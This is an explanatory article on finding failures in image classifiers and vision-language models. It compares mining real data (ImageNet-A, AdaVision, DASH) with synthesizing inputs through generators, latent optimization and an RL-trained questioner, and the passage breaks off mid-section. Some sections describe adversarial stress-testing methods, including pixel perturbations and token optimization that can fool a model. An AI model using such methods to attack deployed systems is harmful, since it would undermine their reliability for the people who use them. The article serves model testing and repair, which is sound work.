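# Searching for model failures: mining real data or synthesizing inputs

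## What is a search for model failures, and where can its inputs come from?

A search for model failures tries to find inputs on which a trained AI model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The model may classify images, answer questions in text, or, if it is a vision-language model (VLM), take an image and text together and answer in text. Developers run these searches before release to repair a model or decide whether to release it, and outside researchers run them on models already in use. The two main methods are mining and synthesis. Mining means searching through a collection of existing inputs, called a corpus, such as web photographs or recorded conversations. Synthesis means making new inputs, for instance with an image generator, and often adjusting them until the model errs.

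### Why a test score is not enough

Researchers usually measure a model by running it on a fixed set of questions with known answers and reporting the share it gets right. That share is a weighted average over the kinds of input in the set. If one kind makes up 1% of the set and the model fails on all of it, accuracy drops by one percentage point, just as it would from scattered, unrelated mistakes. If the set contains no inputs of that kind, the failure does not affect the score.

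Radiology has the clearest cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.87, but the AUC was 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the standard treatment, and 0.77 on those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on the untreated patients, who are the ones at risk of dying.

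That classifier is long obsolete, but the problem persists. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open vision–language models 6,048 yes/no questions about images from the same X-ray collection. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, while two others detected 38% and 67% of them. The two that detected none described the signs of a collapsed lung in fluent medical prose, then answered without hedging that the signs were absent. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger detected 19 of the 432.

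Both failing models scored only 52% to 53% overall, on questions where a coin flip scores 50%, so their averages were already a reason to distrust them. MedGemma, in the same audit, is a better example of a failure that is not visible in the average. It had the highest accuracy of the five models (70%) and caught 95% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, but it also reported atelectasis on about 68% of the X-rays that did not show it.

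Stronger models have weak areas too. On *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over workplace documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in five of eight subject areas but fourth in finance. Some failures also fall outside what the test set measures. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a small VLM for phones whose average over 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3 during training. Over the same period, the number of long answers in which the model got stuck repeating itself rose from 4 to 17 out of 395. None of the 17 benchmarks could detect this. The developers found it with a separate test they had built for it, and a further round of training reduced the count to 1.

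A model may also behave safely in a small trial but produce something dangerous once it handles billions of requests (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A test set of a few thousand items is unlikely to contain a one-in-a-million failure.

### Failures, systematic failures and oracles

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing. The law requires the taxi to stop and stay stopped. If it drives past, the scene is a *failure*, meaning an input on which the output is wrong or unwanted by a stated standard, in this case the law. The *oracle* is whatever decides that the taxi broke the rule, which can be a person, a detector or another model. A *systematic failure* is a describable group of inputs on which the system fails far more often than on inputs in general. "Stopped school bus with flashing lights" describes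 such a group if the taxi breaks the rules there far more often than it does in traffic generally.

The case is a real one. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), because most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Those counts establish failures. They do not establish a rate, which also requires the number of stopped buses that the cars handled correctly. (A driving system also has many parts, so the fault need not lie in its vision.)

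The rate is what the formal definition turns on. For a description *d*, there is a systematic failure when

P(failure | the input fits *d*) ≫ P(failure)

The left side is the failure rate over inputs that match the description, and the right side is the failure rate over all inputs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines a "bug" this way. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses nearly the same formula for image classifiers, but with a plain "greater than" sign.

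HuatuoGPT-Vision illustrates the definition. It got about 47% of all the X-ray questions wrong, but 100% of those where the lung had collapsed. It detected 64% of the cases of infiltration, another finding on the list, so it was not answering "no" to everything.

The sign ≫ in the formula has no agreed threshold, so "far more often" remains a judgement. The description *d* must be one that someone could apply to fresh inputs. Otherwise, someone could collect all the model's errors and call them a group, which would have a 100% failure rate by construction.

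The oracle is harder to get right than the formula. Software testers have long struggled with the "oracle problem", the difficulty of reliably judging whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a program that identifies leap years and returns "false" for 1900. To check that answer, the tester has to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In just over half of the 83 studies the paper reviews, the oracle had no written specification to check outputs against.

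A search makes oracle mistakes a bigger problem, because it collects them along with the model's mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 20 questions in 1,000, and the stored answers are wrong on another 10. An automatic comparison flags about 30 cases, a third of which are not model failures. That fraction grows as models improve, and it can be even higher in practice. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a human audit of 100 mined VLM failures, in which 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a stored label that the image contradicted, and 18 were ambiguous.

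Synthesis has its own version of the problem, because altering a photograph can change the right answer as well as the model's answer. If a tester turns a red car orange, for example, "orange" becomes correct. In *VLTest*, a method for testing VLMs with altered images and texts, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) call a changed answer only a candidate. It becomes a confirmed failure when an oracle, which is another VLM, judges that the altered input is valid, that the original right answer still holds, and that the model's output is wrong. The oracle confirmed 81.7% of the candidates, and human labelers agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of its confirmations. That is good enough for counting failures in bulk, but people would still reject roughly one in twenty to one in ten of the confirmed failures.

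### Finding similar inputs and making new ones

Nobody can look through billions of images by hand, so mining needs a measure of similarity that a computer can apply quickly. It gets one from *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, in such a way that similar inputs lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

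cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Retrieval* means embedding a query and fetching its nearest neighbours, the items in a corpus whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

For images, the standard tool has been CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in one shared space, so that a sentence can be used to search for photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, which embed a batch of *N* pairs at each training step. Training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairings and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size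 of 32,768, which gives about a billion pairings per step. As a result, in an example from the survey *Generative Models* (2026), the phrase "a photo of a cat" is embedded near photographs of cats.

CLIP is now an old model. Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both included in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026), use the same two-network design, and Meta trained its encoder on about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Researchers have been slower to replace CLIP in failure searches, partly because searching billions of images requires a ready-made index of their embeddings, and the public indexes they have used contain CLIP embeddings.

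Synthesis starts from a *generator*, a model that produces images or text. An image generator usually turns a set of internal numbers, its *latent*, into a picture. In the generator that Duan and colleagues use, the latent is a grid of codes drawn from a fixed vocabulary of "visual words". Replacing one code wherever it occurs changes the corresponding visual content throughout the image.

If the latent consists of continuous numbers, a tester can also use gradient-based optimization. The tester picks a quantity to increase, such as the probability that a VLM answers "yes" to a question whose right answer is "no". The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the latent would increase that quantity. The program shifts all the numbers a little in those directions, generates the picture again and repeats. Computing the gradient requires access to the tested model's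 internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. A tester without that access can still swap codes and observe how the model's answers change.

### The range of input sources

It helps to line up the possible sources of inputs by how far the searcher intervenes in what the model receives.

One end of the range is a representative sample, which contains inputs in the same proportions as real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a sample. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI draws recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It is also likely to miss rare failures, since one that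 occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

The searcher can instead select difficult inputs from real data. OpenAI also maintains a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Every prompt in the set came from a user, but difficult prompts are more common there than in real use, so a model's failure rate on the set is little direct evidence of its failure rate in use.

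A search can also retrieve inputs from a web corpus that nobody has sent to the model. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looks for photographs in which a VLM reports an object that is absent. It retrieves the images by CLIP similarity from ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection, and uses an object detector as the oracle. The photographs are real, but people may never show them to a VLM and ask about that object.

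Inputs sampled freely from a generator are no longer records of anything. The searcher asks the generator for "a photograph of a fly on a flower", or for a hard question about a picture, and tests the model on the output. The boundary between this approach and optimization is blurry. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a question-writing model that is rewarded when a VLM answers its questions incorrectly, with another VLM checking the answers. It found 126 failures, against 109 for the best method without such training. The training optimizes the generator, but the questions are still ordinary samples from it.

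Optimizing a generator's latent steers each input toward failure. Augustin and colleagues also do this, adjusting an image generator's inputs until the VLM outputs "yes" and the object detector finds nothing. Because the generator produces every candidate, the result tends to still look like a photograph.

Optimizing raw pixels removes that constraint. Augustin and colleagues note that this typically produces an adversarial example, an image containing a pixel pattern that fools the model but that a person would not recognize as the cause. The equivalent for a language model is to optimize the tokens, the words and word fragments it reads. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so the search swaps one for another, and it can end in gibberish because nothing restricts it to ordinary language. Such failures matter a great deal if someone is attacking the model, but they reveal much less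 about how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Three distributions and four standards of comparison

The formula for a systematic failure compares two rates, which have to be measured over some population of inputs. "All inputs" could mean the inputs users send, those in the corpus or those the generator produces. These distributions differ, so inputs matching the same description can fail at a different rate in each.

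In the chest-drain example, four out of five collapsed lungs in the corpus had already been treated. A hospital that used a model to sort incoming patients would need it to detect collapsed lungs before treatment. Although the X-rays are real, a score computed from them doesn't measure how well the model would do that.

Williams and colleagues measured the gap directly for conversations. They predicted how often new models would misbehave after release, using either recent ChatGPT traffic or WildChat, a public corpus of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The predictions from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44, so WildChat was a usable but less accurate substitute. Generated inputs are further removed from recent traffic, since they depend on the generator's training data and the searcher's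 prompts.

The sources can be compared by four standards, including realism and coverage. An input is realistic if it could have come from the world and its right answer is what the tester takes it to be. Coverage is the share of a model's failures that a search can reach. Random samples miss rare cases, a corpus contains only what somebody recorded, and a generator is limited to the inputs it can produce. The oracle also limits coverage. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, a larger teacher model looks for the small model's errors, so any error the teacher cannot detect is missing from the catalogue.

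Relevance to deployment depends on how often users will meet the failure and how much harm it does when they do. An input can be fully realistic and still irrelevant, like a real photograph that nobody will ever upload. The last standard is dependence on the embedding, or how much the findings would change if the search used a different measure of similarity. A random sample of conversations does not depend on an embedding at all. *DASH* uses CLIP embeddings to fetch the first images, to fetch more images like the ones the model got wrong, and to sort the results into groups.

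## How does mining find failures in real images?

The simplest way to mine real images is to run a model on many of them and keep those it gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, a test set for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object. For 200 of those kinds, they downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. They deleted every photograph that ResNet-50, a standard classifier at the time, got right.

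The dragonfly photographs show how much work this takes. The filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 (11%), removing any photograph that the classifier labeled correctly in even one of ten crops. Some confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, were very common, so a second filter capped how often each could appear. That left 1,452 dragonfly photographs, from which graduate students picked 80 clear ones by hand.

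The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified about 2% correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same objects. The failures were therefore not limited to ResNet-50.

Those scores are out of date. By 2022 a much larger classifier, ViT-H/14, got 83.9% of ImageNet-A right, according to Gao and colleagues. A fixed set contains the mistakes of the model used to filter it, so once later models stop making those mistakes, searchers can't use the set to find the ones they make instead. Building a new set with a stronger model takes a larger pool of photographs, because the model gets fewer of them wrong. If a new classifier failed on 0.1% of dragonfly photographs instead of 11%, a searcher would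 need about a hundred times as many photographs to collect the same number of failures.

ImageNet-A is also a poor guide to systematic failures. While sorting the images, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed patterns, such as classifiers associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. But they had discarded the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so nobody can use the set to calculate how often ResNet-50 fails on hummingbird feeders.

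### Looking near known failures

If failures come in groups, a searcher who has one failure can look for others nearby. Singla, Chegini and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Debugging*, used this idea to repair a ResNet-50. They began with 1,031 photographs that it had misclassified, all from 160 classes that are difficult even for strong classifiers. They then searched Flickr for the class names and collected about 952,000 images, many of which did not show the object named.

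For each misclassified photograph, they retrieved 46 of the most similar Flickr images found under the correct class name. They measured similarity with embeddings from DINO, a network that learns from images without labels. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet plus the roughly 47,000 retrieved images.

The test set was 719 separate photographs that the original model had misclassified, so that model scored zero by construction. The new model got 29.6% right. Adding the whole Flickr pool gave only 23.1% and cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 160 classes from 62.9% to 49.2%. The fairest comparison is with Flickr images drawn at random from the same classes, equal in number to the lookalikes. Adding those gave 20.2%, so choosing lookalikes added about nine points. The rest of the gain probably came from having more pictures of those classes and from retraining itself,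 since a newly trained network rarely repeats all of the old one's mistakes.

Singla and colleagues concluded that DINO features find similar images much better than ResNet features do, but their repair results support this only weakly. One version of DINO gave the 29.6%, but another gave 27.0%, and ordinary ResNet-50 features gave 28.1%.

Data-Centric Debugging assumes that images resembling a failure are useful for fixing it, and never checks whether the original model fails on them. That is reasonable for gathering training data, but finding new failures requires running the model on the retrieved images.

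### How AdaVision searches

AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues built, runs the model and keeps a person involved throughout the search. For example, a user might try to find out when an object detector misses stop signs.

1. The user types a topic, "stop sign". AdaVision embeds the phrase with CLIP and fetches the nearest images from LAION-5B, a public corpus of more than five billion links to web images with their captions.
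2. AdaVision runs the detector on these images. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.
3. AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favouring those where the model was confidently wrong, and averages their embeddings with random weights. It blends this average with the embedding of the topic to form the next query.
4. It fetches the neighbours of the new query and drops near copies of images the user has already seen. A small classifier, trained on the user's marks so far, moves likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic images to the bottom.
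5. When a topic runs dry, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. AdaVision asks it, for instance, what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see, and shows it earlier topics with high failure rates. The user decides which suggestions to pursue.

The blending uses a formula called spherical interpolation. If *q*ᵢ is the averaged embedding of the images and *q*ₜ is the embedding of the topic, the next query is

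*q* = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] *q*ᵢ + [sin(λα) / sin α] *q*ₜ

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is the topic alone when λ is 1, the images alone when λ is 0, and a point on the arc between them otherwise. If the failures so far show stop signs with snow on them, the next images will tend to show more of these, even though the user never typed "snow". Including the topic in the query helps keep the search from drifting to snowy scenes with no sign in them.

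### What people found with it

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related subject. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14 on bananas and brooms, another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested the captioning model OFA-Huge on scenes in kitchens and elementary schools. Each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a basic version that only fetched images for the topic they typed.

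People found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the basic version. The study counted a topic as a bug once it had produced eight or ten failures, depending on the task. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 people found at least one bug and 12 found two or more. With the basic version, 16 found at least one and only one person found two or more. Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. ViT-H/14 often labelled a banana on a kitchen counter as a microwave, though no microwave was visible.

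The basic version lacked the blended queries, the automatic sorting and the topic suggestions, so it's unclear from the user study which of them helped. A smaller experiment tested the blended queries separately. Over 12 broad topics, with 100 retrieved images for each, they retrieved clearly more failures than the topic's name alone. A bigger problem is that "ten failures" is a count, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

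Gao and colleagues took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and fetched new images for each from LAION-5B. ViT-H/14 failed on an average of 28.5% of these images, compared with 1.3% of images fetched with a plain description, such as "a photo of a banana". The difference is easily large enough to fit the definition of a systematic failure.

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors on a test set and writes a caption for each cluster. Even after they left out the many captions that made no sense, the failure rate was 7.3% or 8.6%, depending on how Domino wrote the captions. AdaVision did better partly because a person spent up to 20 minutes on each kind of object, watching the model fail and rewording the topic. Domino could use only the errors in ImageNet's validation set, and a strong classifier makes few errors there. AdaVision's topics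 also carried over to another model, since ResNet-50 failed on 56.9% of the images for the 30 topics that people had found while testing ViT-H/14.

Gao and colleagues also write that AdaVision's bugs have failure rates "orders of magnitude higher" than those found by the method of Wiles and colleagues, which tests classifiers on generated images. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to accept as stated. A failure rate depends heavily on the model, as the jump from 28.5% to 56.9% on identical topics shows. It also depends on what counts as a failure, and AdaVision's users accepted any answer that named something in the picture. A rate two orders of magnitude below 28.5% would be under 0.3%, which is less than ViT-H/14's failure rate on plain photographs of the same objects. The gap may therefore come more from the different set-ups than from any advantage of mining over synthesis. A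 fair comparison would use the same classifier and the same definition of failure for both methods. The comparison with Domino did this, and AdaVision's failure rate was three to four times Domino's.

### Repairing the failures

Developers have little use for a failure that occurs on only a handful of odd images, so Gao and colleagues tested whether AdaVision's topics captured broader failures. They fine-tuned one copy of ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of the 30 topics, and another copy on 600 images retrieved with plain descriptions of the same objects. They then tested the original model and both copies on new images for the 30 topics.

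| ViT-H/14 | Accuracy on the topics, LAION-5B images | Accuracy on the topics, Google images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 72.6% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| After 600 plain images | 82.5% | 82.9% | 88.5% |
| After 600 AdaVision images | 91.2% | 90.6% | 88.4% |

The rise from 72.6% to 91.2% may overstate the model's improvement, because the test images came from LAION-5B through CLIP retrieval, as did the images that exposed the failures and the images used for the repair. CLIP retrieves a particular subset of the world's photographs of bananas on kitchen counters, and the model might have learned to handle that subset without getting better at the subject as a whole.

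That is why the Google column matters. Gao and colleagues collected those images with Google Image Search, which uses its own collection and its own ranking, and removed near copies of the LAION-5B images. Accuracy still rose from 76.7% to 90.6%, so most of the repair carried over. The starting figure is informative too. Before the repair, ViT-H/14 failed on 23% of the Google images, nearly as many as the 27% it failed on in LAION-5B, so the failures themselves were not an artifact of the corpus. (Both sets come from the web, though, and neither is a sample of what users of a product would upload.)

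Much of the improvement did not require finding any failures. Plain images alone raised accuracy by 9.9 points on LAION-5B and 6.2 points on Google. The search accounts for the roughly eight further points that the AdaVision images added in each case.

A model can also get more lemons right by labeling more images as lemons, whether or not they show one. ViT-H/14 had often mistaken lemon tea for consommé, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the repaired model could still recognize consommé and 18 other contrasting topics. Accuracy on these did not fall. The repair also helped with failures that involved the same kinds of object but were not used in training. Accuracy on those rose from 61.0% to 74.7%, compared with 65.6% after training on plain images.

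The models in these experiments are all old now, so we can learn little about current models from their particular bugs. The search procedure has remained more useful, and Augustin and colleagues still relied on CLIP retrieval in 2025.

### The limits of a web corpus

Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for specialized images such as medical scans or satellite pictures, and that CLIP probably represents them poorly. So AdaVision in its original form would be little help in finding the untreated collapsed lungs that a classifier misses. Singla and colleagues suggest that a network of hospitals could use its own scans as the corpus instead.

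Image corpora have gaps even for ordinary objects. One of Domino's captions described a large banana in an abandoned building, and Gao and colleagues could not find a matching image to test it on. Augustin and colleagues point out that when a model fails on an unusual image, the corpus may contain too few similar images to show whether the failure is systematic.

The way LAION built LAION-5B probably makes some failures harder to find. LAION used CLIP to select images that matched their captions, so images that CLIP misreads are likely to be scarcer in the corpus than on the web. Models that use CLIP as their visual component may fail on those images.

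Duplicates are another problem, because without a filter, ten "failures" could be ten copies of one photograph. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimated that about 700 million images, a third of the English part of the corpus, were duplicates. One picture appeared more than 5,000 times. AdaVision drops any image whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with an image the user has already tested. The threshold is a compromise, because finding systematic failures requires images that are similar but not copies.

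Mining also takes a lot of human labour. Graduate students spent several months choosing the photographs for ImageNet-A and a companion set. AdaVision is far quicker, but at 20 minutes per class, going through ImageNet's 1,000 classes once would take over 300 hours. For detectors and captioning models, the user only marks outputs as wrong, so someone usually has to draw the right box or write the right caption before developers can train on those failures.

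Access to the corpus has also changed. LAION is a non-profit that publishes links to images, not the images themselves. In January 2023, LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a new index for quickly searching all of LAION-5B. That December, Stanford researchers reported that the corpus contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION (2023) took its datasets offline. Fondant's developers, who make a data-processing tool, found that the search index was also gone and that there was no alternative. They built a substitute from another collection, but it covered only 9.25 million images, about one six-hundredth of LAION-5B.

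In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched child-protection organizations' lists of known material, and millions more that its own filters flagged as suspicious. A stricter version also leaves out most sexual images, so it would be a poor place to look for a content filter's failures. Re-LAION-5B adds no new images, and the underlying web crawl ends in September 2022, so mining it can't find anything that first appeared after that date.

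Researchers now have to request access to the corpus, and LAION's announcement does not mention a public search index. Large-scale mining is still possible, since Augustin and colleagues mined Re-LAION-5B. It may not need much hardware. Webster and colleagues compressed the CLIP embeddings of two billion images enough to search them for duplicates in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

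Smaller ready-made collections also exist. ClickHouse, a database company, offers 100 million LAION-5B embeddings for trying out its search software. This is just under 2% of the corpus, which is enough for common objects but not for rare combinations. If a topic had 50 matching images in the full corpus, the number Gao and colleagues used to measure each failure rate, a random sample of this size would contain about one of them.

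## How are failing images synthesized, and when is one a valid test?

Gao and colleagues could not find a photograph of a large banana in an abandoned building. An image generator can make fifty such pictures within minutes, and a tester can then adjust each one until the model being tested makes a mistake. What the tester can learn from these failures depends on whether the search can change the pixels, the latent from which a generator produces them, or only the prompt.

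### Changing the pixels directly

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let *x* be the image, *L*(*x*) the quantity to increase, such as the classifier's score for a wrong label, and δ a small change to the image. Then

*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ

where *g*ᵢ, one entry of the gradient, is how fast *L* rises as number *i* increases. If no number may change by more than ε, the best the search can do is move every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises *L*. The total rise is then ε Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ|.

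That sum has 150,528 terms, so it can be large even when ε is tiny. Each number has 256 brightness levels. If the gradient entries are all about the same size, then on this approximation, shifting every number by one level raises *L* as much as moving 590 of them from one end of the scale to the other. A person would see no difference between the original and shifted images. No one could describe the pattern of shifts either, because the sign of *g*ᵢ can flip from one pixel to the next and need not follow the outline of an object.

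Ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to have the same effect. Changes of the same size but with random signs would mostly cancel, so their combined effect would typically be about 390 times smaller (the square root of 150,528). *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore treats such images mainly as security tests.

### Searching through a generator

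If the search adjusts a generator's latent *z* instead of the pixels, the chain rule gives the gradient as

∇*L*(*z*) = *J*ᵀ *g*

where *g* is the pixel gradient from before and *J* records how much each pixel value changes when each latent number changes. Multiplying by *J*ᵀ removes any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce. BigGAN, an older generator trained on ImageNet, has a latent of only 128 numbers, so a search through it has 128 directions to move in instead of 150,528. Moving along them tends to change things like pose, colour and style, which people can see. Larger latents leave more room for oddities. The one in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, has 16,384 numbers.

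DASH follows the gradient in roughly this way. A tester who sees only the classifier's output scores can use trial and error instead, as Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) did in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*:

1. The program generates an image that the classifier gets right and keeps its latent.
2. It makes 25 variants of the latent by adding random noise.
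3. It generates an image from each variant and computes a margin, which is the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label. A negative margin means that the classifier has erred, and the search stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps the ten variants with the lowest margins, splices pairs of them together and adds fresh noise. If the last round brought no progress, it doubles the noise.
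5. It repeats this for up to 250 rounds, never letting a latent number leave the range that the generator normally uses.

Maryam and colleagues tried three kinds of generator on five classification tasks, with two starting amounts of noise. With the larger amount, the search made the classifier err from at least 97% of the starting images for every combination of generator and task. The classifiers were old and fairly weak, but the result suggests that it is easy to produce an image that changes a classifier's answer, and that the hard part is establishing that the new answer is wrong.

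### Generating images from a description

Wiles and colleagues sample images from a text-to-image model, without optimizing anything, and look for a phrase that makes errors more common. That phrase is the description that a systematic failure requires. One of their examples starts with a ResNet-50 and photographs of flies.

1. They ask Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, for realistic photographs of a fly and run the classifier on each. The share it gets wrong is the baseline.
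2. They collect the errors. They can also group those that share a wrong label and have similar embeddings, which saves work later.
3. Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind, captions the failed images in short sentences. One caption mentions a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background.
4. They give the caption to Imagen as a prompt, generate new images and compare the failure rate with the baseline.
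5. They test each sentence of the caption separately and try dropping adjectives. What remains is "it is on a flower".

A caption only suggests why the classifier failed. The fourth step tests that explanation, because the new images can prove it wrong.

Wiles and colleagues counted an error only when none of the classifier's top three guesses was correct. By that standard, it failed on 0.48% of flies without a flower and 4.11% of flies on flowers, about nine times the rate. The rate at which it answered "bee" rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, which the paper gives as a factor of 497. To measure the two "bee" rates, they generated images until the classifier had mistaken 20 flies for bees in each condition, which took 1.4 million images without the flower and 2,800 with it. Since each rate rests on only 20 errors, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 920.

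Stronger classifiers had a milder form of the same weakness. Adding the flower multiplied the "bee" errors by 114 and by 13.5 for two vision transformers, a newer type of network.

The relative differences in failure rate are more impressive than the rates themselves. The same ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the real flies in ImageNet's test set, about twice its failure rate on generated images of flies on flowers. Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen generates more typical, easier flies than the ones people photograph. Failure rates on generated images can therefore be used to compare two prompts, but they are poor estimates of the failure rate on photographs.

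Imagen also makes mistakes. When asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon, it once drew the lemon but no recognizable saltshaker. It drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, twice the 0.72% rate of "bee" errors. In principle, Imagen could have drawn a bee in every "bee" error, since photographs of insects on flowers often show bees.

That is one reason to try real photographs. Wiles and colleagues took 30 results from Google Image Search for "fly" and 30 for "fly on flower". The classifier labelled two of the "fly on flower" images as bees and none of the "fly" images. This is weak evidence, because if the flower made no difference, both errors would still be in the flower group about a quarter of the time. For crayfish, adding "in a net" to the search raised the number of images labelled as chain-link fence from zero to four out of 30, which would happen by chance about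 one time in 18.

In a larger check, Wiles and colleagues took 36 other confusions they had found with generated images, downloaded 100 Google images for each prompt and ran five ResNet-50s on them. In six cases the expected confusion occurred on real images, and each time it was more frequent with the added description. The clearest case was jeeps parked in snow, which the classifiers called snowplows 21.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% for jeeps in general. In the other 30 cases the confusion never occurred, with or without the description.

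Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few images for those failures to appear. That is reasonable for the many confusions that occurred in only about 1% of generated images. But the classifier labeled 75% of the generated images of envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and 42% of those of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. Failures that common should appear among 100 matching photographs. Either Google returned photographs that did not fit the descriptions, or the classifier was reacting to something peculiar to Imagen's pictures.

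The method can also miss descriptions that produce more errors than the one it finds. For Persian cats, it found a green background, which raised the error rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. When Wiles and colleagues prompted Imagen for a cat walking in the snow, the rate was 8.15%. Imagen rarely puts a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it, so snow was unlikely to appear among the failures that Flamingo captioned.

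One remedy is to start from real failures. Wiles and colleagues captioned the photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to a thousand images from each caption, and kept a limited number of those that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which gave them 12,332 images. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random initialization, failed on 78% of them, and a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset failed on 39%, compared with 5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Many of the failures were therefore not specific to the network used to select them.

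*ImageNet-D* (2024) is a later test set of roughly the same kind, made with Stable Diffusion and designed to show objects against varied backgrounds. These experiments and their classifiers are now old. A fixed set of generated failures becomes outdated just as ImageNet-A did, but remaking it requires only a new round of generation.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

VLMs give the tester a second thing to synthesize, since their input includes text. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, the question-writing model, called the questioner, writes two questions about each of 1,000 real photographs of everyday scenes. The verifier, another VLM, judges both the questions and the tested model's answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the questioner, using this reward for each question:

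*R* = *a*(*s* + *w*) · *V*(1 − *C*) − *b*(1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, requires the image and has one clear answer. *C* is 1 if the tested model answered correctly. The questioner is rewarded only if the question is valid and the model's answer is wrong, and is penalized if the question is invalid. The constants *a* and *b* set the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

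The terms *s* and *w* reward variety. To get *s*, the program embeds the question, finds the most similar earlier question that the model got wrong on the same photograph, and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1. The term *w* is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words.

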